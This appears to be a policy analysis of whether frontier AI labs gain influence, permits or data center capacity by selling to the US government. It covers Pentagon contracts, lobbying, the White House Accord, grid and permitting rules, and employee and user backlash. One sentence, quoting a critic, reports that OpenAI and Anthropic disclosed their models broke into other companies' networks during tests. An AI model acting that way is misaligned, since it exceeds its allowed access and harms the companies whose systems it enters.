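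By early December Congress still had not preempted state AI laws, although the threat of lawsuits may have made some state legislators more cautious. OpenAI and Google requested preemption in 2025 and became much larger government suppliers over the next 18 months, but their growth as suppliers had no visible effect on the outcome.

Preemption gives a lab a good reason to lobby but almost no reason to sell chat assistants to the government. Had the ban on state AI laws passed, a lab with no government customers would have escaped the same laws as a lab with many, and so would Anthropic, which had argued against the ban. Smaller companies might have gained even more in proportion to their size, because OpenAI can afford lawyers to follow the rules of 50 states, while a startup with 20 employees may struggle with five.

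### Advice as part of the contract

Sales are more closely tied to influence than to goodwill, since the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements required the labs to give advice. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept sued to obtain. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI and to brief it on where the technology was heading. Their engineers and policy experts would also join military staff in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis or other real situation. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI and brief officials on how adversaries use the technology.

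In return, the Pentagon could show the labs test data for military tasks, brief them on its operations and threats, and share its plans for adopting AI. This information is commercially useful because a lab that knows what the military wants to automate in two years can start building it before a rival outside the program hears of it.

Under the agreements, the labs would also predict what could go wrong with their own next generation of models, through "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The reason given in the contracts is that labs see new capabilities first and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

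Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, considers this a conflict of interest. She used to work on safety at OpenAI, and told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative existential threats. She thinks independent assessments would serve the public better. She also doubted that the labs were fit to design safeguards, given that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

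The arms race with China shows how such a conflict of interest could work. If a lab warns that China will soon have better military AI, the natural response is to buy more American AI, which the lab sells. If it warns that its own model makes too many mistakes to help choose targets, it may lose the sale. A lab can tilt the Pentagon's priorities without saying anything false, by spending more time on the first warning.

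Still, the Pentagon can hardly exclude the labs, because nobody else knows what an unreleased model can do. Khlaaf's objection is strongest when a lab decides which risks matter most, and weaker when it reports test results others can check. A public office with enough staff could challenge the forecasts as a safeguard, but CAISI is small and poorly funded.

The contracts show that selling to the Pentagon can give a lab the chance to advise it, but not whether that advice changed any of the Pentagon's plans. Anthropic had the same advisory role as the other three labs, and the Pentagon still expelled it seven months later in a dispute over policy.

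### Contract terms that become standards

A supplier may also influence policy by agreeing to terms that the government then applies to other suppliers. OpenAI tried this in February 2026, when it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

The most important standard, however, came from the Pentagon. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add language allowing any lawful use to the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused the language and lost its place as a Pentagon supplier, while OpenAI accepted it with a limit on autonomous weapons that goes no further than existing law and policy. This suggests that a lab can get its own wording into a contract but can't change much of what the military wants to do.

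Suppliers have had more success with procurement rules. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) credits Silicon Valley companies with remaking American defense contracting. Palantir's part in this began in 2016, when it sued the Army for planning to develop a new intelligence system without properly considering existing commercial products. Palantir won, and in 2019 the Army chose its software for the job. The labs benefit from the precedent because they too sell finished products that an agency might otherwise pay a traditional contractor to build. But Palantir was still seeking the contract when it sued.

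### People who work for both sides

Staff can bring their company's view of AI into government without lobbying. In June 2025 the US Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They would serve part-time and advise the Army on using commercial technology. The Army planned to keep them out of projects that they or their employers could profit from.

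That rule addresses the most blatant problem, an executive who steers a contract to an employer. It does less about the habits of thought that officers bring from their careers. An officer who has spent ten years building software will tend to see military problems as software problems, and four such officers may make the Army more likely to buy AI, whether or not the seller is one of their employers.

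OpenAI announced its Pentagon award three days after the ceremony. Officials must have started work on the agreement long before then, though the timing looks bad. A company also didn't need to be a supplier to have a seat in the unit, since Thinking Machines had one before it had released a product.

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to send engineers who can work inside the military's combatant commands, which run operations. This kind of access requires a contract. The engineers will see what officers ask for and can suggest what to try next, so they may affect everyday practice more than a reservist who visits a few times a year.

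AI labs also recruit former government officials. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the office that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Such hires know how agencies work, but some of their value depends on who is in power. In a 2012 paper, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. Anthropic hired several officials from the Biden administration, and people around President Trump later held this against the company.

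### Lobbying and campaign money

Labs can also seek influence over policy directly, by lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, the latest full year. This is more than the Pentagon committed to either company when it signed their agreements.

Campaign spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one national set of AI rules instead of many state ones, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports President Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger AI safeguards. That was ten times what the Pentagon had committed to Anthropic when their contract was signed.

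These sums suggest that labs don't see government sales as an adequate substitute for political spending. The reason may be that a donor can support a candidate who agrees with it about state laws, while a supplier mostly deals with officials who want to know whether the software works. The research on fines also suggests this, since it found that campaign donations had an effect and there is no equivalent finding for contracts.

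Political spending also has limits as a way to gain influence. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, yet by June 2025 Trump was threatening to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. The AI political committees also work partly against each other, so some of their spending cancels out.

For a small lab without Brockman's wealth or Anthropic's revenue, a government contract might be a cheaper way to meet officials. The four largest labs can meet them without one. In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that labs should improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed within hours, and within three weeks all of the leading labs were at the White House. Their fame got them this hearing faster than any contract could have, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Congress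 nor the President hurried to act on their requests for regulation.

### Who got a seat at the White House Accord

The September 29 meeting helps test whether access depends on sales. President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary safety commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

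Anthropic signed the White House agreement on frontier AI while the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its last classified systems. An appeals panel had upheld the supply-chain-risk designation that same month, and President Trump had recently mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel". Supplying the military was therefore not a condition of joining. The six companies are all large, but they do not all have government work in common. The President had his own reason to include Anthropic, since the agreement would have looked odd without one of the best-known labs.

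The test is incomplete because Anthropic still had civilian customers under its OneGov deal. Every lab that signed the Accord had sold something to the government or offered it models, so the Accord can't show how officials would treat a lab that had refused all government work.

Taking part in policy talks is also worth little to a lab if every participant gets the same document. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. The standards are only "morally binding", according to the CBS News headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. These terms gave no lab an advantage over another, though all of them benefited if the Accord delayed stricter rules.

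Anthropic may have influenced the Accord's content. Amodei's essay of September 12 had called for "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to this and that the Accord then recommended similar steps for the industry. The order of events fits his account, but he has an interest in claiming influence, and outside audits were not a new idea. If he is right, Anthropic influenced federal policy when its relations with the Pentagon were at their lowest.

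### Who would gain from Amodei's rules

In that second essay, published in November, Amodei asked Congress to turn such commitments into law. He proposed requiring risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to develop the next one. His proposal would also let the government block dangerous training or releases.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks, who by then co-chaired the President's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control. His argument is about fixed costs, which are roughly the same for large and small companies. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04 percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in May 2026, but half the revenue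 of a startup that earns $40 million. The startup might close or sell itself to a larger company, leaving Anthropic with one fewer competitor.

Sacks was especially worried about businesses that adapt models for their own use. A proposed rule would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a common measure of computing power. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he estimated that this was about a hundredth of what leading models use. A threshold that low could reach well beyond the few frontier labs.

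Lawmakers could solve much of this problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 safety law that Anthropic supported, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because users can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

The required wait would fall on labs that use their own models to build better ones, so it is harder to explain as a way to keep startups out. It could still suit a leader, because if every lab slows down by the same amount, the lab in front stays in front. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. But a company that only wanted to hold its lead would have waited for the law, and Anthropic has already accepted some delay that its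 rivals have not had to match. It recently pushed back its release schedule and put off training its next model for six weeks.

Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself at all. His question applies to weak rules that large labs enforce on themselves, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint about strict rules that only large labs can afford. Karpf's criticism applies more to the Accord than to Amodei's plan, because the plan would take the final decision away from the companies. The evaluators' independence in practice would depend on who pays them and who can dismiss them.

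Sacks is not neutral. Venture capitalists invest in the startups that fixed costs would hurt, and he had already opposed the 90-day review. His arithmetic still supports a revenue threshold and a careful definition of which models the law covers, but it is a poor argument against auditing a company with $47 billion in run-rate revenue.

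## Energy, land and permits for data centers

The labs also need permission from several public bodies to build each data center where they train and run their models. The largest of these will use as much electricity as a big city. The plan for a campus in southern Ohio includes 10 gigawatts of new power plants, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. That would supply seven million homes, according to the Free Press Journal.

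Delays in opening large data centers are expensive. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, so a landlord who opened a similar site a month late would lose that much in rent. If selling chat assistants to agencies got a lab its electricity even a few days sooner, the gain could easily cover the cost of the $1 deals.

### Five approvals and who gives them

A developer first needs a site. City and county governments decide whether a data center may go there, unless the land is federal, in which case an agency chooses the developer.

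A federal environmental review is required only when a federal agency has a decision to make, such as whether to lease land, lend money or issue a permit. The White House's environmental council found that full reviews finished between 2010 and 2018 took a median of three and a half years. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023. A privately financed data center on private land may not need a review, so many projects gain nothing from faster reviews.

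State or local agencies issue most air and water permits. The grid connection depends on the local utility, which must check whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility for northern Virginia's large cluster of data centers, warned developers that the biggest new ones might wait up to seven years for a connection.

If the region has too little electricity, someone also has to build power plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical plant completed in 2023 took almost five years from its request for a grid connection to its first commercial power. Some data center developers now install their own gas engines instead, which avoids the wait for a grid connection but requires an air permit.

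| Step | Who usually decides | How long it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Site and zoning | City or county; a federal agency on federal land | Months, or longer if residents object |
| Federal environmental review | The agency that leases, lends or permits | Up to two years by law, often longer in the past |
| Air and water permits | State or local environmental agency | About a year for a large gas plant |
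| Grid connection | Utility, under state and federal rules | One to seven years |
| New power plants on the grid | State regulators and the grid operator | Around five years |

Developers work on several of these steps at once, but any one of them can hold up the rest. SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank, is building a data center campus partly on federal land at a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. The company still had to ask the state's environmental agency for permission to fill streams and wetlands (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028 because they can largely use the local utility's existing equipment. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and that work would last until 2032.

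### Stargate and the permitting order

President Trump first helped the Stargate data center project by publicizing it. He announced it at the White House in January 2025 with OpenAI, SoftBank and the software company Oracle. He offered no federal money but promised to use emergency declarations to help the project get electricity. Construction at its first campus, in Abilene, Texas, had begun the year before.

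Construction has since begun on the project's campuses in Texas and New Mexico. The Abilene campus leads the list of Texas data centers under construction in Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. At the New Mexico campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The full $500 billion plan is much less certain. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a summary of an American trade article, described serious risks to it 18 months after the launch.

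In July 2025 the President signed an executive order on data center permits. It directs agencies to speed up approvals and to encourage projects with loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements, according to Columbia Law School's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*. A project qualifies if its developer commits at least $500 million or the project adds more than 100 megawatts of demand. Neither test depends on a lab's sales to the government. But the order also lets four cabinet secretaries designate other projects, which could allow some favoritism.

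The order cannot waive a state permit. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers* notes that developers face both federal and state requirements. The order's clearest use so far has been on federal land.

### Cold War sites for rent

The Energy Department owns large tracts where it once made nuclear materials, some of which already have transmission lines and water systems. In April 2025 it identified 16 sites that could hold data centers, and in July it chose four to offer first. The department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* suggested that it could pick partners by the end of the year. The department asked for proposals at Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Idaho National Laboratory in September, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI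 data centers* (2025), and at Paducah, Kentucky, in November.

The first selections at these four sites came more than six months late. On July 20, 2026, NNSA chose Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina for a one-gigawatt data center with its own power plants, though this is not a final award (NNSA, 2026). Nine days later the Department of Energy announced that the investment company Brookfield would develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, with the utility NextEra supplying the energy. The campus is due to be completed in 2031, and Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power agreement (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026).

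Neither announcement names an AI lab. Amentum is a long-standing government contractor, and its past federal work may have helped it. But that work was in engineering and nuclear cleanup, which is more obviously relevant to building on a contaminated nuclear site than selling chatbots to federal agencies would be.

### Connecting large loads to the grid

The administration has pushed hardest on grid rules, but this work is the least complete. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, while states regulate the utilities that sell power to customers. A data center that connects directly to high-voltage lines does not fit clearly under either jurisdiction.

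According to the Troutman Energy Report, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC in October 2025 to consider new rules for such "large loads". That December FERC addressed part of the problem by ordering PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, to write clearer rules for data centers beside power plants. The first filings were due within about a month, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*.

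In June 2026 FERC told six regional grid operators to fix their own rules in five areas. The orders do not cover utilities outside those regions, the law firm Linklaters noted. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that they also stopped short of what the administration wanted. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

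PJM also proposed to cut power to large loads that did not bring matching new generation. In October, FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators filed a new round of proposals on November 16. PJM's version would study new data centers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These were still proposals in late November, so no lab could yet have used them to connect a data center.

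They would also be a poor way to reward a supplier. FERC promised a non-discriminatory framework, and its objection to PJM's plan shows that it takes that promise seriously. A grid operator that moved OpenAI ahead of Anthropic because the Pentagon uses ChatGPT would risk a lawsuit.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

In its March 2025 submission for the administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed "AI Economic Zones", where local, state and federal governments would speed up permits for data centers and their power supply. Anthropic's submission asked for a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. That July, Anthropic's paper *Build AI in America* recommended leasing federal land, shortening environmental reviews and using the Energy Department's powers to get transmission lines built.

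The paper appeared in the same week as the President's order, so neither could have caused the other. Still, Anthropic got much of what it had recommended, and every other developer got it too.

OpenAI went further in an October 2025 letter to the White House's science office, asking the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. It also called for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, faster permits and a reserve of materials such as copper, and suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment. Nine days after OpenAI sent the letter, its finance chief caused an uproar by mentioning a federal backstop.

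On $10 billion of eligible construction, the 35 percent tax credit would be worth $3.5 billion, seven times what Anthropic hoped to earn from the whole public sector in 2026. But only Congress can extend the credit, and a data center developer with no government customers would qualify on the same terms as OpenAI.

### OpenAI's lease in Ohio

One project, in Ohio, looks more like a favor to a particular company. The site was among the 16 on the Energy Department's list (Newsday, 2026) but not among the four the department put forward in July 2025. In March 2026 the Energy and Commerce Departments announced that SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, would redevelop it. OpenAI agreed in August to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years. Energy Secretary Wright and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were closely involved, according to the Free Press Journal, and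 OpenAI (2026) thanked the administration for its leadership. An assistant energy secretary was still promoting the project in October (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

The timing could look suspicious because the departments announced the partnership three weeks after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network. The Department of Energy described competitions for Savannah River and Paducah, but its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) mentions none for Ohio.

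The Japanese money described in that announcement is a better explanation. Japan had promised to invest $550 billion in the United States under a trade deal, and $33.3 billion of it would pay for 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants at the site. Lutnick called the partnership a direct result of the President's trade policies. SB Energy also agreed to invest $4.2 billion in transmission lines with the local utility, so other customers would not have to pay for them. A developer with that much to offer did not need a tenant that sold software to the government. OpenAI had other advantages, including its Stargate partnership with SoftBank and its president's large gift to a pro-Trump committee.

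It is also unclear how much federal land OpenAI will use. SB Energy's permit applications covered a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant, according to Forster, and the first buildings may go there. OpenAI says the project combines private and federal land and still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

The chipmaker Nvidia, not the government, guaranteed OpenAI's rent. It agreed to cover up to $105 billion in conditional lease and power payments for OpenAI's Ohio data center, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). In return, Nvidia becomes the site's only supplier of AI chips. OpenAI's finance chief had hoped the government might provide much the same kind of help.

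No other lab is known to have asked for the Ohio site and been turned down. There is also no public case of a lab that sold to the government getting a permit or grid connection that a rival was refused. Officials could have steered the site toward OpenAI privately, perhaps without leaving a trace. But even then, it would be hard to tell whether they were rewarding OpenAI's work for agencies or its ties to SoftBank.

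### Governors, counties and utilities

People outside the agencies that buy AI make most of the decisions that can stop a data center, and they may gain nothing when the federal government pays less for a chatbot. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area.

States can delay the power plants that data centers need. For two months in the fall of 2026, Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centers. One affected project was Stargate Frontier, a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County. Its power supplier already had a permit for 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs. On November 19 the state let the supplier install 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site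 Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026).

OpenAI supplied the Pentagon and dozens of other agencies throughout the pause, but it still had to wait like everyone else. When Texas resumed approvals, it approved about 5 gigawatts of on-site gas plants within a week, and Frontier's extra capacity made up less than two-fifths of that. The next risk is also at the state level. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, campaigned on pausing all data center permits until new safeguards are in place, though she acknowledges that she can't stop projects that already have permits.

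Hinojosa was one of several candidates who won in November on promises to restrict data centers. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that these wins led OpenAI to discuss whether to revise the capacity it expected in 2027. The company evidently did not expect its standing in Washington to protect it from governors.

SpaceX is an even better test, because it sells far more to the federal government than any other owner of a frontier lab. It plans to spend more than $74 billion on two AI campuses, one in Cochise County, Arizona, and one at Starbase, its company town in Texas. In early December, both still faced local votes scheduled for December 9 (Sean, 2026, *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses*). Although SpaceX launches the military's satellites, it still needs a county permit and a power contract for the Arizona project, and the Texas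 project depends on a tax decision.

Utilities can be just as hard to persuade. In August 2026, Microsoft, one of the federal government's largest software suppliers, was disputing a Wisconsin utility's terms for serving its planned data centers there, according to Utility Dive (2026).

Good relations with a national government have not been enough abroad either. After its 2025 memorandum with Britain, OpenAI planned a British branch of Stargate. It paused the project in 2026 because of regulatory obstacles and high energy costs, according to Washinmura's *OpenAI in Talks to Lease Giant Ohio Data Center* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The memorandum was not a sale, but ministers were publicly committed to working with the company.

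A lab might still think government sales are worth a gamble, because opening a data center sooner is so valuable. Even a 1 percent chance of opening a site like SpaceX's one month sooner would be worth $12.5 million in rent. But the lab could spend the same money on winning over the people who actually decide. OpenAI seems to be doing this in Ohio, where it promised a $40 million community fund shaped by residents' priorities and up to $84 million in credits for its coding tool, at $100 each for about 844,000 students.

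### Anthropic found computing power without federal favor

Anthropic secured a large supply of computing power after the President expelled it from federal agencies in February 2026, which suggests that government customers matter little for infrastructure. In May SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. The total is nearly $45 billion, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

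The deal was Anthropic's third large computing commitment to become public in five weeks, according to devtake, which also reported $100 billion of planned spending with Amazon. Aesop Academy (2026) put a separate commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion. Mowshowitz calculated from Anthropic's prospectus that its computing commitments totaled roughly $800 billion by late October. Some of these plans must have been under discussion before the break with the Pentagon, but the suppliers went ahead after it.

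A reasonable objection to this example is that Anthropic mostly rents its data centers, from companies on good terms with the federal government. SpaceX, Amazon and Google all sell to federal agencies. Perhaps Anthropic benefits indirectly from their political favor, and a lab that wanted to build its own data centers would need political favor of its own.

But labs normally rent data centers, even when the government favors them. OpenAI will use Ohio data centers that SB Energy builds, owns and operates. Vantage is building Stargate Frontier for OpenAI, and Oracle owns the chips OpenAI uses in New Mexico. The landlords' own sites don't clearly depend on federal favor either. Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus 1 near Memphis, which Musk's xAI opened in 2024, a year before xAI's Pentagon contract. The county health department issued the permit for 15 gas turbines there. If some landlords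 do have useful connections in Washington, their tenants can benefit without selling the government anything.

Renting has other drawbacks. Google and SpaceX both make models that compete with Claude, and Semafor described AI companies as both rivals and sources of revenue for one another. If SpaceX decided it needed Colossus for its own models, Anthropic would have three months to replace about 300 megawatts of capacity, while a new grid connection can take years.

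## Reputational costs among users, staff and the public

Government work can also drive away a lab's other customers and its employees. A user who dislikes what the Pentagon might do with ChatGPT can delete the app in seconds, and a researcher with the same worry can take a job at a competitor. How strongly people react depends largely on what the government does with the model. Few people object to a model that digitizes tax forms, but many object to one that helps soldiers choose targets or officials watch citizens.

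### Google gave up Project Maven in 2018

Google was the first big AI developer to face this problem. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage, partly to help find targets. Several employees resigned. Managers resisted at first but then chose not to renew the contract, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft took over the footage analysis, so the Pentagon kept the technology (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

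Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It also became wary of defense projects in general, so the dispute over one contract probably led it to miss out on others.

The promise lasted until February 2025, when Google deleted a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue", as Dubach notes in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Almost 600 employees signed a letter of protest when news of the likely deal leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. This time Google didn't back down, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked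 with the military and would continue to.

Google employees had lost much of their bargaining power since 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened technology workers' position and made it harder for them to organize. She said Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic's refusal had led to its expulsion. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because the company had never clearly told them.

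More Google employees have a personal reason to object to military work than in 2018, although they have less power to stop it. Most of the company's engineers had nothing to do with Maven in 2018, but anyone who improves Gemini in 2026 may be improving a model that the military uses. They can't find out how the military uses it on a classified network. The DeepMind researcher worried that work meant to do good might now harm people without enough oversight.

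### OpenAI's deal came hours after Anthropic's expulsion

OpenAI faced a faster reaction in 2026, from customers as well as staff. Altman announced the agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network on the evening of February 27, hours after the President had expelled Anthropic. He had publicly supported Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so critics accused him of undercutting a competitor he claimed to agree with. US and Israeli military action followed that night, and Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026) described Altman's timing as going from bad to worse.

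The next day OpenAI published part of the contract and three "red lines", or uses it would not allow: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI would keep its models on its cloud, not install them on devices such as drones, and employees with security clearances would help monitor their use. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It also said the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stood in February 2026, so later changes would not loosen the limits.

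Critics focused on what those laws already allowed. Data brokers sell location records from phone apps, browsing histories and financial details. Legal experts told Fortune that US agencies can lawfully buy such data and give it to an AI system, which could combine the records into a detailed picture of someone's life. OpenAI's original terms restricted only the monitoring of "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this would have left purchased data available.

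Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and on March 2 OpenAI published new wording that prohibits the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it buys. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement. When Axios reported the changes, the two sides had agreed on the wording but had not formally signed it.

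Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new surveillance language a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for monitoring that officials describe as incidental. Because only part of the contract is public, unpublished clauses could weaken the surveillance language.

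Altman told employees that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement. He said the company had been trying to calm the dispute, but the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment supports his point, since OpenAI got better terms within three days of asking. Waiting until Monday might have avoided some of the anger, though probably not the complaint that OpenAI had taken a rival's place.

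### Staff letters and one senior resignation

The best-known staff protest began before OpenAI's deal. A letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. More than 200 employees had signed by February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. By March 10, nearly 900 people had signed.

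The total is therefore a poor measure of anger at OpenAI, whose employees supplied only about one in eight of those first 450 signatures. It better reflects opinion among Google's staff, though Google still signed its own classified deal two months later. More than 100 of Google's AI employees had also written to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits as Anthropic's, according to The Decoder. Dean later joined more than 30 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI in filing a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

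OpenAI's clearest loss was Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work since November 2024 and announced her resignation on March 7. She believed AI had an important role in national security but objected that surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to ARY News' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026). Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist who stayed, wrote publicly that he didn't think the Pentagon deal was worth it.

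One senior resignation is a small loss for a company of OpenAI's size, but counting resignations leaves out researchers who turned down job offers or worked less willingly afterwards, as well as the effect on management. Altman announced the new terms in a message to employees, some of whom were asking for independent lawyers to review the whole contract. Staff pressure may well have helped produce the amendment, but customers were protesting at the same time, so it's hard to say which mattered more.

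### Users deleted ChatGPT and downloaded Claude

The market research firm Sensor Tower published the most detailed figures on users. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on Saturday, February 28 from the day before. Over the four days to March 3, removals averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. They rose another 8 percent on March 3, the day after OpenAI published its new terms.

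The table shows how much other measures changed from one day to the next in the United States.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday, February 27 | Up 14% | Up 37% |
| Downloads, Saturday, February 28 | Down 13% | Up 51% |
| Daily users, February 28 | Down 13% | Up 5% |
| Daily users, Sunday, March 1 | Down 5% | Up 8% |
| Rank in Apple's US App Store, February 28 to March 3 | 2nd | 1st |

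Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and on March 2 they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose 28 percent on Friday and another 25 percent on Saturday, so some of the new users paid.

Several of these figures are less dramatic than they look. Sensor Tower didn't say how many people removed ChatGPT, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775 percent on Saturday, doubled on Sunday and rose 480 percent on Monday to more than 5,000, which implies only about 50 on Friday. Much of the fall in daily users was due to the weekend, since the number was only 2 percent lower than in the previous week. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

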